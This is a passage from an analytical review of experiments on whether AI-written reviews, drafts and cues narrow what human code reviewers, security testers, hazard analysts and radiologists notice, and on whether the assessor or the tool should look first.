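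The experiment also can't show whether the instruction narrowed attention, because the researchers had tried to remove every fault except the two security flaws. One reviewer in the first group said they missed a flaw because they were concentrating on the code's structure and readability. Reviewers thinking about security may have paid less attention to structure, much as auditors under time pressure kept up their main task and neglected the signs of fraud. Repeating the experiment with two security flaws and two ordinary bugs would show whether reviewers given the instruction find more of the flaws but miss more of the bugs.

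### Comments from an earlier reviewer

In many companies, a code reviewer can see what colleagues have already written about the same code. *Primers or Reminders?* (Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli, 2020) examined whether such a comment makes the next reviewer look for more bugs of the type it mentions and overlook others. The researchers planted bugs of more than one type.

The 85 developers in the experiment each reviewed one of two pieces of Java code. Each piece had three bugs, two of one type and one of another. About half the developers saw a comment that pointed out one of the two bugs of the same type. The researchers then counted how many developers found the second bug of that type and how many found the bug of the different type.

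In the first piece of code, the comment was about a missing check for "null", the value Java uses when there is no data. A program can crash if it treats null as real data. Reviewers rarely look for a missing null check when one part of a program passes data to another, because they expect the first part to have done the check. In the second piece of code, the comment was about an unusual input that makes the program give the wrong result, a problem reviewers normally look for.

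| Comment about | Bug | Found with the comment | Found without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing null check | Second missing null check | 13 of 21 (62%) | 2 of 17 (12%) |
| Missing null check | Wrong result | 14 of 21 (67%) | 14 of 17 (82%) |
| Wrong result | Second wrong result | 10 of 22 (45%) | 8 of 25 (32%) |
| Wrong result | Missing null check | 13 of 22 (59%) | 16 of 25 (64%) |

The comment about the null check pointed to only one bug, but reviewers who saw it were about five times as likely to find another that nobody had marked. The suggestion broadened what they noticed rather than narrowing it. The comment about a wrong result made no significant difference, presumably because the reviewers were already looking for such bugs.

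Spadini and colleagues conclude that comments are helpful reminders and do not distract reviewers from other types of bug. The evidence that they do not distract is weak. In both pieces of code, reviewers who saw a comment found the other type of bug less often, by 16 percentage points in the first and 5 in the second. Neither difference is statistically significant, but the groups were small. If the comment in the first piece of code really lowered detection from 82 to 67 percent, an experiment with 21 and 17 reviewers would find a significant difference only about one time in five. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting such a loss, the researchers would have needed nearly 120 reviewers in each group.

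Across both pieces of code combined, reviewers who saw a comment found the other type of bug 63 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent for the rest. The margin of error around this difference runs from a loss of about 28 percentage points to a gain of about 11. A collapse in detection is therefore unlikely, but the results are consistent with either no loss or a loss large enough to matter to a software company.

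Spadini and colleagues considered their sample size and argue that a difference of this size would be trivial even if it were statistically significant. That seems too dismissive for the first piece of code, where 18 percent of reviewers missed the other type of bug without the comment and 33 percent missed it with the comment. The researchers also tested whether developers are immune to this kind of influence. About 70 percent were susceptible in a separate task with words flashed on a screen, so immunity doesn't explain the result.

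A single comment also takes little time to read. An AI-written code review may contain many more comments, so this result may not apply there.

### Prompts for hazard analysis

Safety engineers sometimes work from a list of particular hazards, such as those that caused trouble at a company's earlier plants. Such a list resembles the students' list of 17 diagnoses and should help most when the new plant is much like the old ones. Other prompts give only a way for things to go wrong, and the engineer has to work out the hazard. A HAZOP team, for example, applies words such as "more", "less" and "reverse" to the flow in each section of a plant. Construction crews may go through sources of energy, such as gravity, motion and electricity, and ask how each could hurt someone on the site.

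The experiments with code suggest that general prompts have an advantage, because they can lead people to risks that nobody has listed. A comment about one missing null check led reviewers to another, and the word "security" helped reviewers about as much as a checklist that pointed to both flaws. Similarly, an engineer on the Mars Polar Lander who asked what would happen if each signal came too early might have found the false touchdown signal, even if nobody had listed it.

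But a prompt doesn't supply missing knowledge. The engineer would also have needed to know that the landing legs could produce such a signal, just as the code reviewer needed to know that MD5 is weak. If the assessors lack that knowledge, bringing in a landing gear specialist would be more useful than adding another line to the checklist.

Checklists don't reliably improve the inspection of software requirements. Braz and colleagues cite two studies in which inspectors found no more defects with a checklist than without one. They also cite an experiment in which students using a checklist found more problems and raised half as many false alarms. The results may differ partly because a reminder only helps with something people would otherwise neglect. An experienced chemical engineer doesn't need a reminder about excess pressure, but might benefit a lot from one about what happens when two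 alarms sound together.

An organisation could find out what its assessors neglect by asking them what they look for before showing them any checklist. This is how Braz and Bacchelli found that so few developers think of security. The answers would differ between teams, so a standard checklist is likely to remind many people of things they already check.

The choice of prompt matters more under time pressure. Students with a list of diagnoses took 12 to 25 percent longer per patient than those who only wrote down their own ideas, though both groups ordered about the same number of tests. The students had no tight deadline, but a hurried engineer would have to take that extra time from the search for unlisted hazards. Braz and colleagues built their checklist from one with 78 items, while the instruction that produced most of the improvement in their experiment takes a few seconds to read.

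## Reviewing code with an AI-written review in hand

An AI-written review takes much longer to deal with than a one-line instruction because the reviewer has to check each comment. This means finding the lines it refers to, working out whether the problem is real and deciding whether to keep the comment.

### How checking displaces searching

It is tempting for a developer with an AI review to check its comments first and search for other problems with whatever time and energy remain, because progress through the comments is easier to see. If the review lists nine problems, a developer who has kept or deleted six comments knows that three remain, and finishing the list gives an obvious moment to stop. The search for other problems has no clear end, and after half an hour without finding any, the developer can't tell whether the code is sound or the bugs are somewhere else.

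Suggestions can take up a reviewer's time even when they are meant for someone else. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes a system at Meta that turns a reviewer's comment into a patch, a small code change for the code's author to accept. In a randomised trial in late 2024, reviewers spent 6.7 percent longer looking at each piece of code when the patches appeared on their screens. The more patches there were, the longer reviews took, even when reviewers neither accepted nor rejected them. Meta then collapsed the patches on reviewers' screens, and in a second trial the extra time fell to a statistically insignificant 1.2 percent.

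Meta measured review time but did not measure whether reviewers found fewer bugs, and its reviewers were free to take longer. Under a deadline, reviewers would probably make up for the extra minutes by spending less time on the open search.

### An experiment with planted flaws

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, tested what happens when developers start from a finished review. They collected 72 reviews from 29 developers, who averaged 11 years of programming experience. The code came from six small programs, each in a Java and a Python version. The researchers had planted 48 flaws across the 12 versions, such as duplicated code, misleading documentation and logic errors.

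In a third of the reviews, the developer had no review to start from. In another third, the developer started from a review by GPT-4. For the remaining third, the researchers wrote a review that pointed out every planted flaw, had ChatGPT reword it, and told developers it had been generated automatically.

| | No review to start from | GPT-4 review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems in the review supplied (mean) | – | 8.8 | 4.0 |
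| Problems in the developer's final review (mean) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted flaws found (median) | 50% | 50% | usually 100% |
| Total time (mean) | 42 min | 56 min | 57 min |
| Total time (median) | 37 min | 42 min | 50 min |
| Different lines commented on, all developers together | 484 | 371 | 407 |

Developers kept an average of 89 percent of the problems listed in GPT-4's reviews. They saved no time and may have lost some, although the differences in time were not statistically significant. They also reported more problems, but many of the extra ones were minor. Two other developers rated the severity of each problem from 1 to 3. The planted flaws averaged 2.2, the other problems that developers found unaided averaged 1.8, and the other problems in GPT-4's reviews averaged 1.6. One of GPT-4's comments was that some logic was sound but could be explained better. GPT-4 missed a bug,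 however, that made a program convert hexadecimal numbers in base 8 instead of base 16.

The result for the planted flaws is harder to interpret. GPT-4's reviews identified 42 percent of them on average. Developers working unaided found half of the planted flaws, so if those given the AI review had kept all the flaws it identified and found half of the rest, they would have reported about 71 percent, but they reported only 50 percent. Tufano and colleagues conclude that the AI review biased developers, who then found hardly any further planted flaws.

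That may be right, but GPT-4 may also have found mostly flaws that people find anyway. If developers would have caught all of the 42 percent of flaws that GPT-4 found without its help, the total would stay at 50 percent even if they searched as well as before. To tell these explanations apart, someone would have to look only at the flaws GPT-4 missed and compare how often developers found them with and without its review. This should be possible because the researchers have published their data.

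Tufano and colleagues warn that their study, with only 24 reviews in each group, may have been too small to give a clear answer. In their statistical model, the estimated effect of the GPT-4 review on the odds of finding a planted flaw is almost exactly zero, but the margin of error runs from halving the odds to doubling them. A developer who finds half the flaws unaided might therefore find anywhere from a third to two thirds of them with the GPT-4 review.

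The complete review listed only the four planted flaws, so it allows a rough check that avoids the problem of overlap. Developers who had it kept nearly all four and reported 9.6 problems in total, so they added about 5.6 of their own. Developers without a review reported 7.7 problems. About two of those would have been planted flaws, which leaves about 5.7 others. By this count, having a correct list of four flaws did not reduce the number of other problems developers found.

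This is some evidence against narrowing, though a count of problems doesn't necessarily show a change in how serious they are. The list was also short, and the developers had no time limit. On average they took 15 minutes longer than those without a review. With a 42-minute limit, the developers with the complete review might well have missed some of the problems they found themselves.

### When several people read the same AI review

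Tufano and colleagues found no clear difference in how many lines each developer commented on, with or without a review from GPT-4. But together, the developers who started from GPT-4's reviews commented on 371 different lines, 23 percent fewer than those who started without one, because they more often commented on the same lines as each other. In the Java version of a program that converts numbers, three developers working unaided reported eight problems in places where neither of the other two had commented. Three developers with GPT-4's review reported three such problems.

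The difference in distinct lines could be due to chance, which the researchers didn't test. The 24 reviews in each group covered 12 programs, or about two reviews per program, and a single comment attached to a long stretch of code can add many lines to the total. A comment also doesn't always identify a real bug, so some of the variety among unaided developers may have been mistakes.

If the loss of variety is real, it matters most to teams that use several reviewers because different people notice different things. In an invented example, each reviewer has a 40 percent chance of finding any given bug. An AI review that points to half of the bugs raises the chance of finding those to 70 percent and lowers the chance of finding the others to 10 percent, so each reviewer still finds 40 percent on average.

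| Number of reviewers | Bugs found by at least one, no AI review | Bugs found by at least one, all with the same AI review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 64% | 55% |
| 3 | 78% | 62% |
| 5 | 92% | 70% |

A company that tested its reviewers one at a time would see no change. With five reviewers, the share of bugs that everyone misses rises from 8 to 30 percent, and the AI review left out nearly all of those bugs. A team could keep some of the variety in what its reviewers notice by giving the AI review to only one or two of them.

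### What newer review tools leave to people

GPT-4 is now an old model, and it reviewed each program from a single prompt. Current review agents can search a whole project and run code before they comment. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, tested such agents on bugs from the history of open-source projects. Human reviewers had caught half of these bugs before the code was added, and the other half were found only later. The best agent, which used Claude Opus 5, caught 71.9 percent of the bugs within its five most important comments. Opus 4.6, a model from about five months earlier, caught 47.7 percent.

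The test is built so that human reviewers score 50 percent. Yang and colleagues calculate that people and the best agent together would catch 82.1 percent of the bugs. They add the bugs the agent caught to those people had caught in the past, so they assume that people who read the agent's comments first would still find everything they found without them.

Everything the people add to the combined figure depends on this assumption. The agent missed about a fifth of the bugs that human reviewers had caught, which is 10 percent of all the bugs in the test. If reading the agent's comments made people miss half of those bugs, the combined figure would drop to about 77 percent. If they missed all of them, it would drop to 71.9 percent, the same as for the agent alone but still far above the 50 percent that people caught without the agent.

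Agents were worse at finding bugs in large changes and bugs that a reader can't see in the changed lines alone. They did much worse on two private projects at a large company, where finding more of the bugs required knowledge of the project. People were relatively better at noticing code that would be hard to maintain, and agents at noticing severe bugs. A reviewer who spends their time confirming the severe bugs an agent reported may therefore overlook problems that only someone who knows the project would see.

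The gap is wider for text that no program can test. In *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, a different team, Yang, He and Zhou (2026), studied changes to instruction files, which tell coding agents how to behave in a project. Missing content and factual errors made up 24.6 percent of the concerns that human reviewers raised and 5.4 percent of those that AI reviewers raised. AI reviewers commented much more on surface structure. The researchers also ran three current review agents on these changes, and the agents raised only 1.3 to 3.9 percent of the 1,962 concerns in the test. The scoring gave no credit for valid concerns that the earlier reviewers hadn't raised. A second human reviewer would probably also miss many of the first one's concerns, so a human score would make these percentages easier to interpret.

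*From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (Asada, Nakasaka and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller gap at a Japanese company. The researchers hid human reviewers' comments on past code changes and gave a model up to three attempts to raise the same points. It failed in 627 of 974 cases. The company had already selected most of these comments as worth turning into general rules, so they aren't typical review comments.

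Human reviewers also do things that a list of defects leaves out. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) examined 278,790 review discussions from 300 open-source projects. More than 95 percent of the AI agents' comments pointed out a defect or proposed an improvement to the code. Human reviewers also asked why the code's author had written something a certain way, requested tests and explained conventions. Developers adopted 56.5 percent of the human reviewers' suggestions and 16.6 percent of the agents'.

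Asking why the code exists can expose a mistake that no single line contains. If reviewers ask fewer such questions when they have an AI review in front of them, that would be a form of narrowing. The records contain only what people and agents wrote, so they can't show whether the same people would have asked more of these questions without the agents.

Expectations alone can change what reviewers look for. In the eye-tracking experiment *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), some reviewers changed their criteria when code was labelled as written by a language model. Those who trusted AI more expected fewer logic errors and more quality or consistency problems, while those who trusted it less concentrated on the logic. Similarly, a reviewer who believes an agent reliably catches logic errors may stop looking for them, even in a file where the agent has made no comments.

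In the survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 46 percent of developers worried that relying too much on AI would make reviews shallower. They had useful strategies for the other severe problems they reported, such as inaccurate comments, but none for this one. In October 2026, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* was still calling for controlled studies of automation bias and fatigue in people who review AI-written code. Benchmarks of newer agents measure only the agents' reviews, not the people who read them.

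### Security testers with an AI agent

The most relevant recent experiment comes from penetration testing, in which testers attack a computer system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) matched 40 testers in 20 pairs, mainly by experience. One randomly chosen tester in each pair could use Claude Code, a coding agent, running the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, while the other had no language model. Each tester had eight hours to attack a copy of the same network.

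| | With the agent | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Valid findings per tester (mean) | 15.3 | 5.6 |
| Valid findings per tester (median) | 14 | 2 |
| Different findings, whole group | 104 | 62 |
| Findings that only this group made | 58 | 16 |
| Testers with findings inside the internal network | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

The agent helped a great deal, and the group that used it found more per person and covered more ground. This differs from the pattern in Tufano and colleagues' study, perhaps because the agent carried out attacks for the testers instead of giving them a list to check. The testers could send it in a new direction and let it work, so they got more searching done in eight hours.

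Testers with the agent tended to take the same route. Of the 13 who reached the internal network, 12 got in through the same entry point. Two of the three unaided testers who got in used a gateway that nobody with the agent managed to exploit. Findings also overlapped more in the group with the agent, where an average of 2.9 testers made each finding, compared with 1.8 in the unaided group. Some of this overlap is unavoidable, because testers who each find more of a limited set of weaknesses will more often find the same ones. A fairer test would compare groups with equal numbers of findings, which means about seven testers with the agent against all 20 without it.

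The 16 findings that only unaided testers made included ten of high severity and one critical. The agent may have drawn testers away from serious weaknesses, but the comparison can't establish this. Many findings came from only one or two people, so two unaided groups of 20 would also have differed from each other. A second unaided group would show how many unique findings to expect by chance.

The agent's reports also affected when testers stopped searching. When the agent reported that it had run out of ways to take control of a machine, one tester asked it to explore more broadly, and it got into the internal network. Another tester accepted a similar report that no viable attacks remained, and stopped. Such a report may influence a tester in the same way that the message "Cancer Absent" beside a mammogram influences the person reading it.

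### Checking a list of threats

Security specialists also do a kind of hazard analysis called threat modelling, in which they look for weaknesses before anyone builds the system. They often work from catalogues of known threats. *The Role of Catalogues of Threats and Security Controls* compared field-specific catalogues with general ones in a study with air traffic management professionals. Such a comparison can show which catalogue works better, but not which threats people miss because both catalogues omit them.

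Experiments with language models can have a similar limit. Mbaka and Tuma (2024), in *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models*, designed an experiment in which participants receive a list of threats to a software system, half of them bogus, and decide which are real. Participants get advice from ChatGPT, a diagram of how data moves through the system, both, or neither. The researchers tried the design on 41 master's students before a planned study with practitioners.

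This is a sensible way to study checking, which takes up much of a security team's time. But participants score points only for sorting the threats on the list, so they would get no credit for noticing a serious threat missing from it. Even if ChatGPT's advice doubled their accuracy, the experiment couldn't show whether it made them less likely to think of threats that aren't listed.

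## Whether the assessor or the tool looks first

Engineers who use a tool to draft hazard lists can read its draft before or after making their own list. The draft can't influence engineers who haven't seen it, so working alone first looks like an easy way to prevent narrowing. In the "competence shadow" paper of March 2026, Siddique argues that whether the same tool improves or degrades an analysis depends entirely on how engineers use it. He uses a model to try to calculate how much the order matters, and researchers in medicine have tested the effect of order directly.

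### The competence shadow

Siddique imagines a company that builds humanoid robots to look after elderly people at home. A language model trained on general robotics literature might draft a list of hazards that includes mechanical failures and collisions but omits the ways a person with dementia could misunderstand the robot. An engineer who starts from that draft may then think mainly about mechanics and collisions too. Siddique calls this effect the competence shadow and attributes it to four mechanisms. As in the earlier example, each mechanism reduces the engineer's chance of finding a hazard that the draft omits. The chance is multiplied by 0.8 for the draft's framing, 0.3 for attention lost to checking, 0.7 for lack of confidence in findings that the draft doesn't support, and 0.6 for time compression.

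Siddique multiplies together the multipliers for framing, attention and confidence to get α, which is 0.168. He calls the multiplier for time γ. He also needs q_AI, the share of all hazards that the AI draft contains, and q_h, the chance that an engineer working alone with full time finds any given hazard.

The formula follows from what can happen to a single hazard. The draft contains it with probability q_AI, and Siddique assumes that the engineer then always keeps it. The draft omits it with probability 1 − q_AI, and the engineer then finds it with probability α × γ × q_h. The expected share of hazards in the finished analysis is therefore

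Q = q_AI + (1 − q_AI) × α × γ × q_h.

Siddique sets q_AI at 0.65 and q_h at 0.85, which gives

Q = 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.168 × 0.6 × 0.85 = 0.68.

An engineer with no tool finds 85 percent, compared with 68 percent for an engineer who starts from the tool's draft, so the draft has made the analysis worse. The engineer's own discoveries account for only 3 of the 68 points.

Siddique compares this arrangement with three others.

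| Arrangement | How it works | Siddique's score |
|---|---|---|
| AI draft first | One engineer checks and extends the draft | 68% |
| Independent work | Three engineers and the AI make separate lists, which a lead analyst merges | 88% |
| Paperwork only | Engineers do all the analysis, and the AI formats it and fills in templates | 84% |
| Engineer first | One engineer makes a list, then the AI suggests additions | 90% |

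For independent work, he assumes that people and AI share some blind spots, so that 12 percent of hazards escape everyone. With *k* engineers, the score is

1 − 0.12 − 0.7 × (1 − q_h)^*k* × (1 − q_AI).

When the engineer goes first, the AI can only add to what the engineer has found. Siddique assumes that seeing the engineer's list makes the AI 30 percent less likely to find something new, and that the engineer accepts 70 percent of what it does find. The score is then

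q_h + (1 − q_h) × 0.7 × 0.7 × q_AI.

### Problems with the model

Siddique's multipliers are illustrative, and the evidence he cites isn't enough to replace them with measured ones. In a field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, for example, AI lowered consultants' performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond its abilities. This supports the idea that a tool can make skilled people perform worse, but we can't use it to determine whether the multiplier for framing should be 0.8 or 0.98.

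The paper also contains an error that could mislead a safety team. An AI draft does no harm to the total when Q is at least as large as q_h, which requires

q_AI ≥ q_h × (1 − αγ) / (1 − αγ × q_h).

With Siddique's values, the right-hand side is about 0.84, but the paper gives 0.74. A team that trusted the printed figure might adopt a tool that finds 75 percent of hazards. By Siddique's formula, the finished analysis would contain 77 percent of them, eight percentage points less than an engineer would find alone.

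The comparison between arrangements is also uneven, because the 88 percent for independent work comes from three engineers and the 68 percent for checking the AI draft comes from one. Three engineers who each checked the AI draft would reach 73 percent, and one engineer working independently of the AI would reach 84 percent. That 84 percent is just below the 85 percent for an engineer with no tool, which makes no sense, because the merged list contains everything the engineer found. The error arises because Siddique subtracts the shared blind spots from the score for independent work but not from the unaided baseline. With three engineers, the AI adds less than a fifth of a percentage point to what they find without it, so almost all the benefit comes from the extra engineers.

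Unequal time distorts the comparison further, because Siddique gives the engineer with the AI draft 24 hours and the engineer with no tool 40. He writes that time compression also affects an engineer who goes first, but he leaves it out of that formula. The table applies his assumptions to 100 hazards, of which the AI can find 65, and gives everyone equal time.

| Time and order | Found of the 65 | Found of the other 35 | Total |
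|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours, no tool | 55 | 30 | 85 |
| 40 hours, AI draft first | 65 | 5 | 70 |
| 40 hours, engineer first | 60 | 30 | 90 |
| 24 hours, no tool | 33 | 18 | 51 |
| 24 hours, AI draft first | 65 | 3 | 68 |
| 24 hours, engineer first | 49 | 18 | 67 |

The engineer finds more hazards without the draft when given 40 hours, but with 24 hours the draft raises the total from 51 to 68. In this model, the draft increases the total once the time falls below about 32 hours, so a manager who is going to shorten the schedule anyway has a reason to want one. Under the short deadline, the total is almost the same whether the engineer looks before or after seeing the draft, but the hazards found are very different. An engineer who looks first finds 18 of the 35 hazards that the AI misses, while one who starts from the draft finds 3.

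The figure of 51 is probably too low, because Siddique assumes that 60 percent of the time yields 60 percent of the findings. People find the easy hazards early. If each remaining hazard has the same chance of being found every hour, a search that finds 85 percent in 40 hours would find about 68 percent in 24, and the draft would make almost no difference to the total. Siddique also assumes that the hazards the AI misses are no harder for the engineer to find than the rest. If they are harder, the engineer would have found fewer of them alone, so using the draft would lose fewer findings.

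Siddique's claim that capability matters less than arrangement doesn't survive his own formula. Suppose a better AI finds 90 percent of hazards and nothing else changes. The total with the draft first is then

0.9 + 0.1 × 0.168 × 0.6 × 0.85 = 0.91,

which is six points better than the engineer alone. Of the ten hazards in every hundred that the draft omits, the engineer finds about one instead of eight or nine. Narrowing is as severe as it was with the weaker tool, even though the total has gone from a loss to a gain. Letting the engineer go first with this AI, for the full 40 hours, would give 92 percent. Order would hardly affect the total, but it would still decide whether anyone found the unsuggested hazards.

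### Cues that appear after a first search

Kunar tested the effect of order on student volunteers who had learned to recognise cancers on mammograms. Each person judged 1,000 images in each condition, 100 of which contained a cancer. Of these 100 images, 60 had a red box marking the cancer, 20 had a box in the wrong place, and 20 had no box.

In one experiment, people either saw the tool's boxes at once or gave an answer first and then chose whether to see them. Those with the choice looked at the boxes in 34 percent of trials, and about as often on healthy images as on images with a cancer. They missed 32 percent of the cancers, against 26 percent when the boxes appeared at once, but their false alarm rate was lower, at 17 percent instead of 30. If engineers behave the same way, they will often not read an AI draft left in a folder for anyone who wants it.

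In a second experiment, people gave an answer before they saw any CAD boxes on the image, and could then change it. They missed 21 percent of the cancers this way, compared with 29 percent when the boxes were there from the start, and answering first did not increase false alarms. Kunar recommends this order for all clinical settings and reports that the US Food and Drug Administration already requires readers to look at the image alone before they use CAD.

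The result is of limited help with narrowing, because the improvement was clear only when the box was in the wrong place. When an image had a cancer but no box, the plainest case of an unsuggested risk, the order made no significant difference. People also said only whether there was a cancer, not where it was, so someone who saw a misplaced box and changed their answer to "cancer" would have counted as finding the real one. Kunar suspects that people did sometimes trust the box in this way, because their second answers took about half a second, too little time for another search. But if that fully explained the improvement, misplaced boxes on healthy images should also have caused more false alarms, and they did not.

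When the box was right, however, people missed more of the cancers if it appeared late (11 percent) than if it appeared at once (6 percent), perhaps because they had become attached to their first answer. A rough calculation from Kunar's averages suggests that showing boxes late would no longer increase the total number of cancers found once the software correctly marked more than about 75 to 85 percent of them. The AI in the Dutch eye-tracking study flagged nearly all the cancers, so a hospital with a tool that good might find more cancers by showing its marks at once.

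People may also search less carefully at first when they know that help will come. In *Is there a safety-net effect with computer-aided detection (CAD)?*, Du-Crow, Warren and colleagues (2019) had 52 people without medical training search artificial images for clusters of tiny calcium deposits, a possible sign of breast cancer. In one condition they searched alone and then again with CAD prompts, while in the other they never got prompts. Eye tracking showed that people who expected prompts covered significantly less of the image in their first search.

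But they did not find significantly fewer of the targets that CAD left unmarked. Perhaps they skipped areas where they were unlikely to find anything, or made up for it in the second search. Kunar takes her results as evidence against the worry that having software as a backup makes people careless, but she compared late cues with immediate ones, so her experiment can't show whether people searched less than they would have with no software at all. An organisation could encourage thorough first searches by leaving out the AI's contribution on a random share of jobs, so that engineers never knew whether they would get it, though none of these researchers tried that.

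### When people keep their first answer

Looking first protects assessors from having the tool narrow their search, but only if they look properly. The tool then adds something only if they are willing to revise their answer. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each looked at 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings were present. Eleven saw the AI's answers from the start, and eight saw them only after recording their own.

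The eight participants revised only 70 of 10,560 answers, about 5 percent of those that differed from the AI's. Judging from the published percentages, the AI flagged roughly 450 findings that they had not reported, and they added 47 of these, about one in ten. Only about half of the AI's flags were correct, so they were right to reject many. But Siddique assumes that an engineer who goes first accepts 70 percent of the AI's correct additions. If the real figure were 10 percent, the score for having the engineer go first would drop from 90 percent to 86, hardly better than having no tool.

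The experiment gives little sign that answering first prevented narrowing. When the AI failed to flag a finding that was present and that radiologists usually agree on, radiologists who saw its answers at once missed the finding 27 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for those who answered first. This comparison is weak because the AI missed only about 16 of the 91 findings in the whole set of images. The order had a slightly larger effect on whether radiologists accepted false flags. Those who saw a false flag at once accepted it 41 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for those who answered first.

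Other people have been more willing to revise. In *Supporting Researcher Control in AI-Assisted Social Media Analysis* (2026), participants who labelled posts before seeing the AI's labels changed about 16 percent of their own. About half of their final labels still differed from the AI's, but there was no independent set of correct labels, so the participants could have been either stubborn or right. The pathologists studied by Rosbach and colleagues estimated the percentage of tumour cells two weeks before they saw the AI's figures. On average, their final estimates were about halfway between their first ones and the AI's, whether or not that made them more accurate. An earlier judgement may need to be recent to influence people much. It is also easier to compromise on a percentage than on a yes-or-no answer.

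The way a tool presents a disagreement may matter too. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) gave 70 American doctors written cases and a version of GPT-4 set up to discuss diagnoses. Twenty-seven of the doctors could use the AI from the start. The other 43 first answered using ordinary resources such as medical databases. The AI then compared its answers with theirs, showing where the two matched and where they differed, and the doctors had to decide whether to keep or change their own.

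| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors' own first answers | 75% |
| Doctors who answered first, after seeing the AI's analysis | 82% |
| Doctors who had the AI from the start | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The doctors who answered first did use the AI. Their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. The three-point difference between the two orders could be chance, but doctors who had the AI from the start scored nine points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, a significant difference.

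In both of these medical experiments, the AI did at least as well on average as the people it was helping. Seeing its answer first makes people follow it more closely, which was therefore likely to raise their scores. We can't tell from either result which order is better for someone whose job is to find what the tool has missed. Everett and colleagues graded whole answers and did not separate out the diagnoses the AI had failed to suggest.

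### Help at the start or at the end

Evidence from sleep medicine favours having the assessor look before the tool, at least for counting. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), people marked arousals, which are brief interruptions of sleep, on overnight recordings. Some had an AI's marks from the start, and others used them as a quality check at the end. The late check improved the accuracy of total counts about four times as much as having the marks from the start, and it greatly reduced undercounting. However, timing had no significant overall effect on whether people identified individual arousals correctly. Most participants preferred to have the AI from the start because it made the work quicker and left them more confident.

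*When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2026) reports the experiment closest to hazard analysis. In ten workshops, 54 people worked in teams to list the possible benefits and harms of two AI systems, a chatbot companion and a program for allocating donated kidneys. AI help improved the assessments of the chatbot but made little difference for the kidney program, where specialist knowledge mattered more. Teams used the AI less while thinking of harms and more when grouping them and planning safeguards.

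Govers and colleagues recommend that an AI should offer hints instead of solutions during the early search, and only when a team is stuck. The advice is sensible, but it comes mainly from what participants did and said they wanted. The workshops compared teams with and without AI and did not compare early help with late help. We also can't tell from the quality ratings whether teams overlooked harms that the AI had left out.

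A tool could also supply material first and its conclusions later. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people rated whether statements were factually correct. They became significantly more accurate when an AI gave them search results and selected evidence, but not when it gave them its verdict and its confidence. A hazard analyst might similarly begin with incident reports from comparable plants and see the AI's own list only after finishing theirs. This would reduce the tool's influence but not remove it, because the choice of reports would still steer the analyst's attention somewhat.

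### Independent readers

Many breast screening programmes already have two people read each mammogram. Kunar describes earlier experiments in which pairs of people missed fewer rare cancers than one person did. People who read the same image separately became less reluctant to report a cancer, and people who read it together became better at telling cancers from healthy tissue.

Keeping the two readings separate takes some effort. *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening* describes Dutch clinics where the second radiologist tried to reach a decision before looking at the first one's report. The report was still visible because hiding it would have been too complicated at the time. If the second radiologist does look first, the hospital has paid for a second reading that is closer to a check of the first.

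An AI can lose its independence in the same way. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who answered first had to paste their answers into the AI together with the case. Although the AI was instructed to analyse the case on its own before considering the doctor's view, its list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48 percent of sampled cases, compared with 3 percent when it had not seen a doctor's answers. A tool that repeats the engineer's hazards is of little use for finding the ones the engineer missed. The engineer can avoid this by running the AI on the system description alone, in a separate session, and comparing the lists afterwards. This would remove the 30 percent loss that Siddique assumes when the engineer goes first.

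Hospitals have long hoped to replace the second reader of mammograms with software. According to Cancer Research UK's *the cadet trial* (2008), a British study of old mammograms found that one doctor using computer-aided detection (CAD) detected as many cancers as two doctors. The researchers worried that doctors might recall women more readily when their decisions didn't affect real patients, so they began a second trial with more than 28,000 women in routine screening. A later systematic review, *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading*, found only four studies that met its standards and insufficient evidence to settle the question.

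Software can also increase false alarms. *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* reports that, on a set of difficult cases, 19 radiologists recognised cancer in 42 percent of readings with CAD and 32 percent without it. With CAD, they also recalled 24 percent of the women without cancer, up from 17 percent. Someone then has to examine those women, just as someone has to investigate every doubtful hazard that a second list adds.

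Starting from another person's list can work well. In *The impact of trained radiographers as concurrent readers*, Nair, Screaton and colleagues (2017) studied a British lung cancer screening trial. Radiographers, the staff who operate the scanners, first marked the nodules they saw. Four radiologists then accepted or rejected each mark and searched for more. The radiologists found 91 percent of the nodules this way and 78 percent when they read alone. The radiologist with the best unaided score gained one percentage point. False detections rose from 0.33 to 0.60 per scan.

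This is the arrangement that Siddique considers worst, with a trained person in place of the AI, and it produced better results than working alone. That result doesn't rule out narrowing, because the analysis didn't separate out the nodules that the radiographers had missed. The list of true nodules also included only those that someone had reported and a radiologist had accepted. If a radiographer's marks led one radiologist to stop searching before finding a nodule, and the other radiologist missed it too, it would not have been on the list.

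### What each order costs in time

Asking people to answer before they see the tool seems to add little time compared with showing it to them immediately. Adding a second person is much more expensive.

| Arrangement | Time |
|---|---|
| Veterinary radiologists answer before seeing the AI | 191 seconds per image, against 189 with the AI at once |
| Doctors answer before seeing the AI | 688 seconds per case, against 631 with the AI from the start |
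| Radiologists start from a radiographer's marks | 7.2 minutes per scan, against 9.1 alone, plus the radiographer's time |
| Two radiologists read each mammogram | About twice the time of one |

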